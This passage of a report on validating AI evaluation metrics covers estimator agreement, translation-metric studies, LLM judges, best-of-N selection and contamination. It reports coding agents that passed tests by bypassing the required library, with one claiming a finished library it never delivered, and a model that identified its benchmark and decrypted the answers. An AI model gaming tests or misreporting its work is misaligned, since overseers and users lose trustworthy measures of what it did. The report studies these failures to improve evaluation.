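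Changing the question produced much less agreement. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models to name the highest tax that a family earning $100,000 should accept. Claude Haiku 4.5's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, depending on the policy, and GPT-4o mini's ranged from $400 to $1,200. Yet both models supported a $3,000 tax in most or all of their votes on behalf of a family earning $75,000. The contradiction is worse because the richer family should be willing to pay more.

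The question format may not be the only cause. Letting the models reason before giving a number multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3, so the open-ended answers were unreliable.

The comparison with people used the same survey text but different respondents. It produced the fourfold and sixfold gaps between people's values and those of the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. For a policy that raised the whole local watershed by one level on the survey's six-level scale of water quality, people's values averaged $316 a year, compared with $1,155 and $1,623 for the two models at an income of $75,000. Across all nine policies, however, Claude Sonnet 5's values correlated with people's at 0.91 and GPT-5.6 Terra's at 0.95. The models largely agreed with people about which policies were worth more, so a study that reported only correlations would have missed how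 much higher the models' values were.

The models also responded more strongly to income. A 10 per cent rise in income raised their values by about 10 to 22 per cent, while surveys of people usually find an increase well below 10 per cent. The comparison is approximate because the human figures are in 2021 dollars and cover watersheds of different sizes, but inflation could explain only a small part of a fourfold gap.

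Agreement between measures is generally stronger evidence when they have less in common, because they are then less likely to agree if they are wrong. Suppose an evaluator thinks a result has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Two estimators that use the same data might agree 95 per cent of the time if the result were right and 90 per cent of the time if it were wrong, so their agreement would raise the probability only to 51 per cent. Two very different measures might agree 70 per cent of the time if the result were right and 20 per cent of the time if it were wrong, so their agreement would raise the probability to 78 per cent.

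Comparing measures that share a lot still helps find mistakes. When two estimators use the same votes, any disagreement must come from the calculations, which an analyst can check.

### A model-based ranking and four outside benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues (October 2026) could rank language models from the same agent runs either by each model's average accuracy across the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard or by an ability estimate from an extended Rasch model, which also accounts for differences between benchmarks, scaffolds and combinations of them. Only nine of the 54 models had run on every benchmark, so a simple average can make a model look worse because it ran on harder benchmarks. The ability estimate is meant to correct for this.

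Hardy and colleagues tested which of the two rankings agreed better with four outside benchmarks. Both rankings used the same runs, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence for either. Two of the outside benchmarks overlapped with benchmarks in the leaderboard, so the researchers removed the overlapping benchmark before calculating both rankings. They then ran a paired bootstrap with 20,000 draws. The table shows Kendall's τ between each ranking and each outside benchmark.

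| Outside benchmark | Models | Average accuracy | Ability estimate | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (using software tools) | 7 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.29 (−0.56 to 1.11) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.29 (0.00 to 0.82) |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 20 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.22 (−0.05 to 0.50) |
| τ²-bench Core (customer service) | 6 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.53 (0.00 to 1.23) |

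The ability estimate agreed better with all four. In the paper's main analysis, which has slightly different figures for SWE-bench Verified, the ability estimate's average τ was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for average accuracy. However, every interval includes zero, and samples of six or seven models are too small for the intervals to be dependable. Leaving out any single model never reversed a difference, although it could reduce the BFCL difference to zero.

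A pooled analysis of 52 observations gave adjusted τ values of 0.63 for the ability estimate and 0.43 for average accuracy. The observations are not all independent, because the analysis counted scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified separately when they came from different leaderboards. The results favour the ability estimate for ranking models across different kinds of task, but are not conclusive.

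### When estimators disagree

An evaluator should first check whether the estimators have the same estimand. Huang reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first on AgentRewardBench when human experts judge success, but GPT-4o ranks first when GPT-4o mini is the judge. The two rankings estimate different quantities, because each defines success by its own judge's verdicts. On τ²-bench, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded raised scores by 17.7 to 20.4 points over a single attempt. Both scores can be correct, and which one to use depends on whether users will get four attempts and can recognise the successful one. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) shows with simulated data that two estimators can each recover their own target accurately and still give very different results.

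When two estimators of the same quantity rank closely matched agents differently, the disagreement may be noise. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, and counted an agent as a clear winner only if its lead was at least two percentage points and had statistical support. Only five pairs had a clear winner regardless of how the evaluator weighted the projects. For 39 pairs, the lead was too small or too uncertain. After an adjustment for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a clear winner.

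If the estimates differ by more than noise can explain, at least one estimator probably relies on a false assumption. The table lists some likely candidates.

| Estimator | Assumption to check | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Share right | All systems faced the same mix of questions | Compare them only on questions that all of them answered |
| Rasch ability | One ability explains every answer | Look for questions that strong systems miss and weak ones solve |
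| Bradley–Terry strength | One strength explains a system's results against every opponent | Leave out one system and see whether the others change order |
| Metric-only difference | The metric does not favour either system | Compare the metric with human ratings on the same texts |

In the eight-question example, exactly two of the three systems solved each of five questions. Under the fitted Rasch model, the chance that A is the one to miss such a question is 6 per cent. A missed two of the five, which has a probability of about 3 per cent under the model. The evaluator should read those two questions. If the answer key is wrong and A was right, correcting the key would put A first on all three estimators. If the key is correct, A may lack a skill that B and C have, and no single ability score describes the three systems well. A buyer whose customers ask a similar mix of questions should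 then choose by the share of questions answered correctly, which puts A first.

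## How the choice of systems and labels distorts a validation study

A metric can look excellent in one validation study and useless in another, because its measured validity depends on which systems were tested and whose judgments were treated as correct. Machine translation has the longest record of this problem. WMT's organisers have compared metrics with human raters every year since 2007, and have changed their method several times after finding that it gave misleading results.

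### One unusual system

Suppose a company tests eight chat systems and finds no correlation between the metric's averages and the experts'. If it standardizes both sets of scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the squared scores sum to 8 on each scale and the products of the paired scores sum to 0. The company then adds a ninth system that scores 6 on both scales. The sum of squared distances from the new mean rises by 36 × 8/9, or 32, to 40 on each scale, and the sum of products rises from 0 to 32. Pearson's r is now 32/40, or 0.80, although the metric still cannot rank the other eight systems. A very bad system that scored −6 on both scales would have the same effect.

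Rank correlations limit this distortion. If the metric orders half of the 28 pairs among the first eight systems correctly, adding the ninth system raises Kendall's τ only from 0 to 0.22.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) used WMT's 2019 data to show how much a metric's correlation with human ratings can depend on just two systems. Across 22 English-to-German systems, BLEU correlated with human ratings at 0.97 and the metric YiSi-2 at 0.92. Without the two worst systems, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.81 and YiSi-2's to −0.01. These translation systems are now out of date, but the paper helps explain why WMT later stopped relying on Pearson's r.

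They identified outliers from the human ratings alone. If a metric and the raters disagree wildly about one system, that disagreement may be the metric's worst mistake, and removing the system would hide it. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very high score to a poor system. Its correlation with the human ratings was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 with it excluded. Reporting both figures is safer than reporting either alone.

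### Few systems and families of systems

A correlation from a handful of systems is very imprecise. The usual interval starts by converting r to

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n systems. With an r of 0.60 from ten systems, z is 0.69 and its standard error is 0.38. The 95 per cent limits for z convert back to correlations of −0.05 and 0.89. Rating more answers from the same ten systems would make each average more precise, but it would not add systems. The company would need about 56 systems to raise the lower limit to 0.40.

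Correlations calculated from only a few systems can be unstable. Mathur and colleagues concluded that WMT had too few systems in 2019 to tell whether metrics become less reliable as translations improve. WMT's organisers had found that, for seven of 18 language pairs, correlations fell towards zero or became negative as they narrowed the comparison to the four best systems, which seemed to show that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues compared groups of four at every level of quality. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with the raters was 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth but −1 on those ranked first to fourth, although the two groups differed by only one system.

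A longer list of systems helps less if many of them are related. Suppose the company tests 20 systems that are really five models, each run with four settings. If a model's four settings get the same scores, the data contain only five distinct points. For an r of 0.60, treating the systems as 20 independent cases gives an interval from 0.21 to 0.82, while treating them as five gives one from −0.60 to 0.97. Real variants differ a little, so the right interval lies between these two. In a bootstrap, the investigator should resample whole families instead of single systems, though five families are too few for this to work well. A family can also create a correlation by itself, much as model size can, if one developer's models score highly on both measures for unrelated reasons.

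### A narrow range of quality

Companies rarely consider buying the worst systems on the market, so they often validate metrics on systems of similar quality, which lowers the correlation between the metric and expert ratings. Suppose the two correlate at 0.80 across the whole market, with both scaled to a variance of 1. The experts' ratings then account for 0.64 of the metric's variance, and the remaining 0.36 is unrelated to them. If the company tests only serious contenders, whose ratings have half the standard deviation, the related part shrinks to a quarter, or 0.16. The unrelated part is still 0.36, so the correlation falls to √(0.16/0.52), or 0.55, even though the metric's errors have not grown.

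The standard correction for this range restriction estimates the correlation in the wider group:

corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

Here U is the standard deviation of the ratings in the wider group divided by their standard deviation in the group tested. With U equal to 2, the formula turns 0.55 back into 0.80. It assumes that the relationship is a straight line, that the metric's errors are equally large across the whole range, and that the company chose the contenders by their ratings.

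The correction also needs the right value of U. If the company found a correlation of 0.40 in an unrestricted group but assumed that U was 2, it would report 0.66.

Psychologists made a similar mistake with employment tests. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that earlier reviews had corrected far too much for range restriction. One reason was that reviewers had estimated the restriction from studies of job applicants and applied that estimate to studies of existing employees, where the restriction was usually much smaller. The paper lowered the estimated correlation between general ability tests and job performance from 0.51 to 0.31.

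A company choosing among the contenders doesn't need the correction, because 0.55 already applies to those systems. If it wants an estimate for the whole market, testing some weaker systems is safer than guessing U.

### Counting pairs of systems

From 2021 to 2023, WMT judged metrics by pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order. Without ties, this equals (1 + τ)/2. In the example with one unusual system, the metric orders 22 of 36 pairs correctly. Its pairwise accuracy of 61 per cent describes it much better than its r of 0.80.

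Pairwise accuracy gives every pair of systems equal weight, even when the raters could barely separate the two. It is also coarse. Gao and colleagues compared 31 metrics on 14 English-to-German systems and found only 14 different values of τ.

WMT adopted soft pairwise accuracy in 2024 to deal with close pairs. For each pair, it uses a p-value from a test of whether one named system is better than the other. A value near 0 is strong evidence that it is, a value near 1 is strong evidence for the other system, and 0.5 favours neither. Then

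soft pairwise accuracy = 1 − average of |p from human ratings − p from metric scores|

The table shows three invented pairs.

| p from human ratings | p from metric scores | Same order? | Pairwise accuracy | Soft pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | no | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | yes | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | no | 0 | 0.04 |

Gao and colleagues call the soft version a heuristic because a p-value does not measure how much better one system is than another. A p-value also depends on the size of the test set. With enough text, even tiny differences produce p-values near 0 or 1, and the soft version approaches the ordinary one.

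Soft and ordinary pairwise accuracy give similar results in practice. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) calculated both in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, and no metric's two results differed by more than 0.033. The soft version sorted the metrics into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10 for the ordinary version. But a statistic that separates metrics well may not rank them correctly. On all six datasets that Gao and colleagues studied, Pearson's r found significant differences between more pairs of metrics than soft pairwise accuracy did, even though outliers can distort Pearson's r.

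### Ranking systems and ranking single outputs

Suppose one system's translation of every text is one point better than another's, and the metric's error in comparing two translations has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are normal and independent, the metric scores the better translation higher only 58 per cent of the time. Averaged over 400 texts, the error shrinks to 5/√400, or 0.25 points, and the metric almost always ranks the two systems correctly. Averaging reduces only errors that cancel out, so it would not remove a bias towards one of the systems.

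Lavie and colleagues' results differ greatly between the two levels. The table shows averages over 14 language pairs. Metrics that do not clearly differ share a rank.

| Metric | System level | Rank | Segment level | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (LLM judge) | 0.849 | 1 | 0.489 | 18 |
| Claude 4 (LLM judge) | 0.833 | 2 | 0.352 | 31 |
| YiSi-1 (similarity in meaning to a reference) | 0.791 | 4 | 0.558 | 1 |
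| chrF (characters shared with a reference) | 0.789 | 4 | 0.554 | 2 |
| MetricX-25 (learned metric) | 0.711 | 9 | 0.530 | 10 |
| Output-only sentinel | 0.572 | 16 | 0.494 | 17 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.509 | 19 | 0.193 | 37 |

The system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracies. The segment-level figures are based on comparisons between translations of the same text, and a tie counts as correct if the raters also gave a tie. Most metrics rarely produce exactly equal scores, so WMT treats small differences as ties, with a separate cut-off for each metric.

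A sentinel is a metric deliberately denied information it needs to judge translations, so if one ranks well, the test is probably flawed. The source-only sentinel receives the original text but no translation. The output-only sentinel receives the translation but neither the original nor a reference, so it can detect clumsy writing but cannot check the meaning.

At the segment level, the output-only sentinel beat all 12 general-purpose LLM judges that the organisers tried. Lavie and colleagues call for more analysis of the segment-level results, noting that the texts were harder, longer and fewer than in earlier years and that the languages were more varied. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Still, a developer who chose GPT-4.1 for its system-level result and then used it to pick the better of two translations would be relying on evidence about a different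 task.

### Four statistics and two winners

The choice of statistic can change the winner even when the systems, texts and ratings stay the same. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, ranked 26 metrics on WMT's 2024 English-to-German data with four segment-level statistics:

- Segment-wise Pearson calculates r separately for the translations of each text, then averages the results. If all but one translation of a text are perfect, a trivial error in the last one becomes an extreme outlier.
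- Global Pearson pools the scores for every text, so a metric gains credit for predicting which texts are hard to translate.
- Tie-calibrated accuracy is the statistic that WMT uses for segments. It ignores the size of differences.
- Pairwise Difference Pearson, their own proposal, takes the differences between translations of the same text, pools them over all texts and calculates one r.

The table shows how six of the metrics ranked.

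| Metric | Segment-wise Pearson | Global Pearson | Tie-calibrated accuracy | Pairwise Difference Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| metametrics | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| COMET-22 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
| metametrics_qe | 19 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Output-only sentinel | 11 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Source-only sentinel | 25 | 13 | 25 | 25 |

The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a text the same score, so it cannot help anyone choose between them. It still ranked in the top half by global Pearson correlation. Its tie-calibrated accuracy was 0.429, and since it predicts only ties, about 43 per cent of the pairs must have been ties in the human ratings. BLEU's accuracy was 0.431, barely higher than the sentinel's.

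Dilanni and Deutsch argue for their statistic partly because it ranks the output-only sentinel lowest. They also tested it on a second and third round of human ratings of WMT's 2023 English-to-German translations, treating each round as a metric. Their statistic ranked the two rounds first and second, while tie-calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth, behind several automated metrics.

These are sensible checks, but they rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, such as that human raters must be better than any metric and that errors of meaning matter more than errors of style. The new statistic is also more sensitive than tie-calibrated accuracy to a single extreme score. An investigator should choose the statistic before seeing how it ranks the metrics, and should include a sentinel to measure how well an uninformed metric can score.

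### Which errors vary among the systems

The choice of systems also affects which quality a metric must measure to do well in a study. Professional raters penalise translations for adequacy errors, which change the meaning, and fluency errors, which make the text unnatural. If the systems differ a lot in adequacy but little in fluency, the human ranking will depend mostly on adequacy, and metrics that detect adequacy errors will look best.

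Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, found that systems varied more in adequacy than in fluency across five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024. The variance between systems averaged 0.36 for adequacy penalties and 0.12 for fluency penalties. Adequacy penalties alone gave the same order as the total penalty for 96 per cent of system pairs, compared with 76 per cent for fluency penalties alone. Part of this imbalance arises because raters consider errors of meaning more serious, but part comes from the choice of systems.

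To reduce the second part, they built artificial systems from the real translations. One had the most adequate available translation of every text, another had the second most adequate, and so on, and they did the same for fluency. On this more balanced set, the metric CometKiwi 22 XXL fell from first to seventh of 13 by pairwise accuracy, while a version of MetricX they had trained rose from seventh to third.

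No real system always produces the best or the worst available translation, so the artificial set has its own distortions. In *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) make this criticism of the earlier paper, which Shayegh also led. They use the real systems but give some more weight than others, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. If the weights sum to 1, the effective number of systems is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. On the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, reweighting changed the order of several leading metrics even though the effective number never fell below 14 out of 15. On the 2024 English-to-German data, the order was mostly stable. They picked these two datasets to illustrate both outcomes, so the comparison doesn't show how common either is.

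Reweighting does not solve the whole problem. Shayegh and Kazemi also found that removing systems at random changes metric rankings, and that the balance between adequacy and fluency is not the main reason for the change. There is also no neutral balance to aim for, because nobody knows what the full population of translation systems looks like. A legal translator and a publisher of novels could reasonably choose different weights.

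Some systems pose a further problem because their developers used metrics to improve them. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic scores may favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose one. In an analysis of systems that optimise for metrics, Lavie and colleagues recalculated the system-level results on a selected group of systems. The result for COMET-22, a learned metric, rose from 0.709 to 0.770 while BLEU's stayed at about 0.77, so the choice of systems accounted for all of BLEU's lead.

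### Labels that surface features can predict

A validation study also needs labels, and a metric may be able to reproduce them without measuring the construct. Suppose a developer asks one model for careful answers and another for careless ones, then labels the careful answers "better". If careful answers are usually longer, a word count will reproduce most of the labels.

Chen and colleagues checked five public label sets for this weakness. They trained simple programs on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters. In four of the sets, each label marks the better of two answers. The programs reproduced 55 to 67 per cent of those labels, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The paper's abstract gives this range for all five sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of individual answers and has no comparable figure.

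The lowest figure was 54.7 per cent, for RM-Bench, whose designers wrote every answer in three styles so that style would not reveal the label. The highest was 67.4 per cent, for human votes from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The figure for RewardBench was 62.4 per cent. Its designers tried to stop judges from succeeding by choosing longer answers but overcompensated, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7 per cent of the time. In another dataset, where the labels came directly from how the answers were generated, the programs reproduced 99.6 per cent of them.

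High agreement with such labels is some evidence of a valid judge, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it is not. The surface program agrees with 67.4 per cent of MT-Bench's votes. A judge that agrees with 90 per cent must therefore be right on at least 22.6 of the remaining 32.6 percentage points, or 69 per cent of the pairs on which the program fails. For a judge with 75 per cent agreement, that minimum is only 23 per cent. Investigators could report the judge's accuracy on those pairs directly.

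The surface programs also had an advantage because they learned from each set's own labels. They did much worse when trained on one set and tested on another, though Chen and colleagues could test only two such transfers. A general-purpose judge that has never seen the labels may not be able to use the same patterns, but a learned metric trained on part of a set and tested on the rest easily could. A predictable label can also be correct. People may prefer longer answers because those answers are more helpful, and Chen and colleagues could not determine whether this explains the MT-Bench result.

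### Labels from models like the judge

Labels can be circular if they come from a model that makes the same mistakes as the judge. Suppose a judge and a labelling model each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 per cent and both are wrong on 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent. If their errors correlate at 0.5, both are right on 72 per cent and both are wrong on 12 per cent, so they agree on 84 per cent. The judge then appears to be 84 per cent accurate instead of 80, and the 12 per cent of questions that both get wrong count as successes.

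Filtering can have a similar effect even when people wrote the labels. An investigator might drop every question on which the second model disagrees with the human label, hoping to remove human mistakes. If the judge's errors were independent of the second model's, the judge would still score 80 per cent on the remaining questions. If the errors correlated at 0.5, it would score 72/80, or 90 per cent, because the filter would have removed many of the questions the judge gets wrong.

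Researchers can also use simple metrics to choose which texts people rate. In the 2025 WMT study, raters saw only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This saves effort, because ratings of near-identical translations add little information. But chrF was also one of the metrics under test, and it came second at the segment level. The selection may have helped chrF by favouring texts with large differences in wording, though we can't tell from the published rankings whether it did.

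For their test of exaggerated claims, Chen and colleagues used different model families to write, screen and judge the edits. They also needed human annotators to check whether the edits changed the claims. In their first attempt at padding that was meant to be harmless, the model that wrote the edits added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. The annotators decided that 67.4 per cent of these 46 edits had changed the claim. If the researchers had labelled the edits by what they had asked the model to do, a judge that correctly noticed the changes would have been marked wrong.

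### Human ratings without a clear definition

People can also supply poor labels, even when they agree with one another. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that labelling is a form of measurement, so it needs an explicit definition of the concept and its own evidence of validity. Most teams rely on agreement between annotators. Several of the interviewed researchers did so because reviewers expect it, even though they knew that high agreement does not make labels correct.

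Pursuing agreement can even make labels less valid. One interviewee's team was looking for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Annotators found it hard to decide how often to count a remark repeated in an exchange full of interruptions, so the team had them label longer passages to improve agreement. As a result, a stereotype repeated five times in a passage counted only once. The interviewee thought that repetition mattered, because hearing a claim five times is likely to influence people more than hearing it once. A metric that counted every repetition would have disagreed with these labels for a good reason.

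Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes of bad labels, which need different remedies. In the helpfulness example they might look like this:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired rater skips the end of a long answer | Retrain the rater or collect the rating again |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't explain whether a polite refusal can be helpful | Rewrite the instructions |
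| Impossibility | The rater cannot see the file that the user asked about | Supply the file or drop the item |
| Subjectivity | Raters value brevity differently | Define whose preferences count |
| Identity | A rater pastes in a chatbot's verdict when the study needs human opinions | Exclude that rater |

Researchers can't tell these causes apart from disagreement between raters alone. Asking the same people to rate some answers again later would help, since a rater with a stable preference should repeat the verdict and a careless one often won't. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, in which only 56 reported such a check.

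## Whether validity survives the metric's use

A validation study describes a metric as it was before people relied on it. Once a company uses the scores to choose answers or train models, the resulting outputs may no longer resemble the ones in the study. The company may also replace the judge, newer systems may improve in ways the metric cannot detect, and models may learn to recognise the test. Any of these changes can make a validity coefficient misleading, even if it was correct when measured.

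### Picking the highest score

Suppose the score of each answer is its quality plus an error. When a company generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it favours both good answers and answers with large positive errors. If quality and error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten scores averages 2.18 above the mean. Half of that is error, so the quality of the chosen answer is on average 1.09 above the mean, while that of the best of the ten would be 1.54 above it. With 100 answers, the average error in the highest score rises to 1.77.

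Selection still improves quality in this case, but rare errors can be more damaging. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a phrase that makes the judge give full marks regardless of quality. A validation study of 200 answers would include about two such answers, and researchers might dismiss both as oddities. The chance that at least one answer contains the phrase is about 4 per cent if the company picks the best of four, but 99 per cent if it picks the best of 500.

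A metric can also have a high average correlation and still fail completely at choosing among answers. In the invented example below, a metric scores three answers to each of three prompts.

| Prompt | Quality of answers A, B, C | Scores of answers A, B, C | Answer chosen | Quality of chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 7 | 7, 8, 9 | C | 7 |
| Medium | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | C | 4 |
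| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | C | 1 |

Scores and quality correlate at 0.80 across all nine answers. For every prompt, though, the metric gives the highest score to the worst answer, C, because its error on C is always +2. The correlation comes entirely from the difference between easy and hard prompts, so it doesn't help someone choose among answers to the same prompt.

### A judge that recovers a fifth of the possible gain

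Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this problem in real data. Each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores that came with the data was 0.47. It fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores.

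To measure how much the judge helped, Landesberg calculated

recovery = (quality of chosen answer − quality of random answer) / (quality of best answer − quality of random answer)

with each quality averaged over prompts. A perfect judge has a recovery of 100 per cent, and choosing at random gives zero. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0 per cent. (The metric in the invented example has a recovery of −100 per cent.)

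Differences between prompts accounted for 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores and 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67 per cent of comparisons. Asking it which of two answers was better raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent on a separate set of 7,000 pairs. But that set included some very easy pairs, and in a stricter test with four candidates and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer.

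Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 prompts. All had a lower correlation within prompts than overall, and their recovery ranged from 18.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. The size of the problem depends a good deal on the judge, and may also depend on where the answers come from. In a pilot that drew all the answers from one model, as companies usually do, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2 per cent. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is very uncertain.

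*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that LLM judges of research agents were less accurate at picking the one sound result from a group with four to seven flawed ones than at telling a sound result from a single flawed one. Some of this drop is inevitable, because choosing from a larger group is harder. If its mistakes were independent, a judge that ranks the sound result above any one flawed result 90 per cent of the time would rank it above all five flawed results in a group only 59 per cent of the time.

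### Training on a metric and building to pass it

Selection can only pick from outputs a system already produces. Training on a metric changes the system, so it can lead to outputs unlike any in the validation study. Suppose lengthening an answer raises its score by five points, while making it more helpful adds only two and is harder to do. Training will tend to make answers longer, and they may soon be longer than any the human raters saw. Landesberg did not test training, but notes that it also depends on differences between answers to the same prompt, so a judge with a weak correlation within prompts would probably provide a poor training signal.

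A product can also come to fit a test without any training, if its builder sees the test results while working on it. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) examined this with two coding agents, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a library of reusable parts. In some runs, they could run the researchers' 222 automated tests of the table's behaviour and see which ones failed, but could not read the test code. The researchers then checked whether four main parts of each library (selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) did anything.

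| Use of the tests | Runs | Tests passed (of 222) | Runs with an unused or missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had no access | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Agent had access but never ran them | 1 | 161 | 0 |
| Agent ran them | 11 | 221–222 | 7 |

The tests needed a web page that displayed the table, so the agents that ran them also built a demonstration page. In seven runs, the agent wrote some of the table's functions directly into that page and left the matching part of the library unused or never wrote it. To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled library code and ran the tests again. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one run, while 12 of the 29 failed in another run where the page did depend on the library. One agent said it had finished the table's building blocks but had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

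The tests fairly measured the library's behaviour when the agents could not run them, because the only code to test was the library's. Once the agents could run them, a score of 222 could come from a complete library or from a page that bypassed it. Access to the tests did help in some cases, since four runs produced working versions of all four parts and passed every test. With two agents and one task, the study can't show how common bypassing is. It does show that hiding the test code is not enough to prevent it, and that telling agents to treat the tests as an aid and not the goal doesn't reliably work either. The GPT-5.5 agent received that instruction in three runs and bypassed the library in both runs where it used the tests.

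### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data, which lets the model answer from memory. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to a random 30 per cent. It will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72 per cent, and outrank a better model that can solve 70 per cent and has memorised none.

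Developers can search their training data for exact copies of test items, but paraphrases and discussions of the answers are much harder to find. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect memorisation from a model's behaviour instead, using 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark. In the clean condition, one copy of a model passed on each question as fully as it could, and a second copy answered using only that message. In the noisy condition, one or more copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy received all their messages together.

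Song and colleagues found that several models often scored higher on questions damaged by noise, by amounts that varied between models, even though such damage should not improve the answers. The researchers conclude that the scattered fragments triggered recall of memorized benchmark material, and that two models with similar scores may deserve different levels of trust.

This evidence is indirect. The clean condition always used one message, while the noisy condition could use several, so the answering copy may have pieced together details that a single message garbled. Song and colleagues assume this effect is small because the clean message leaves out very little. Chance also matters, because if the two conditions give different results on ten of the 100 questions, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about three points. The audit would be more convincing if the same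 procedure produced no gains on questions written after the models' training ended.

Answers can also leak while a test is under way. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, where some of its answers have appeared in papers and blog posts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Those answers were correct but were not evidence of research skill. Removing test items from the training data would not have prevented this.

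### A new judge is a new instrument

Suppose a company's systems averaged 70 last year and 76 this year, but the company replaced its LLM judge in between. If it kept last year's answers, it should have the new judge score them. An average of 75 would mean that only one of the six points reflects a change in the systems.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a particular version of a model together with its prompt format, scoring instructions, text-generation settings, hosting software and parser (the program that extracts a verdict from the judge's text). Under this definition, changing any of these creates a new judge.

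*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tests what happens when an evaluator upgrades the model used as a judge. The July audit covered four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Each model judged the same examples from four datasets, picking the better of two answers in three of them and grading on a three-level scale in the fourth. Yang, Hou and Yang also ran two judges from other families for reference. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched the labels.

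| Dataset | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 32 billion | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (pairs chosen to mislead judges) | 0.463 | 0.678 | GLM-5.1, 0.900 |
| PandaLM (general requests) | 0.779 | 0.769 | MiniMax-M2.7, 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena (people's preferences) | 0.625 | 0.688 | mimo-v2-pro, 0.742 |
| Judge's Verdict (graded technical answers) | 0.595 | 0.530 | GLM-5.1, 0.680 |

A model almost 20 times larger was much better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases on the three paired datasets. After they corrected for the number of tests, only two differences remained significant, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models. None of the MiniMax upgrades produced a reliable gain.

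That does not make the MiniMax releases interchangeable. Two judges that are each right on 85 per cent of pairs can disagree on as many as 30 per cent of them if their mistakes fall on different pairs, so they could rank systems differently. Judges can also differ in their biases. When the researchers swapped the order of the two LLMBar answers, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32.0 per cent of its verdicts, while the MiniMax releases changed between 11.7 and 14.7 per cent of theirs.

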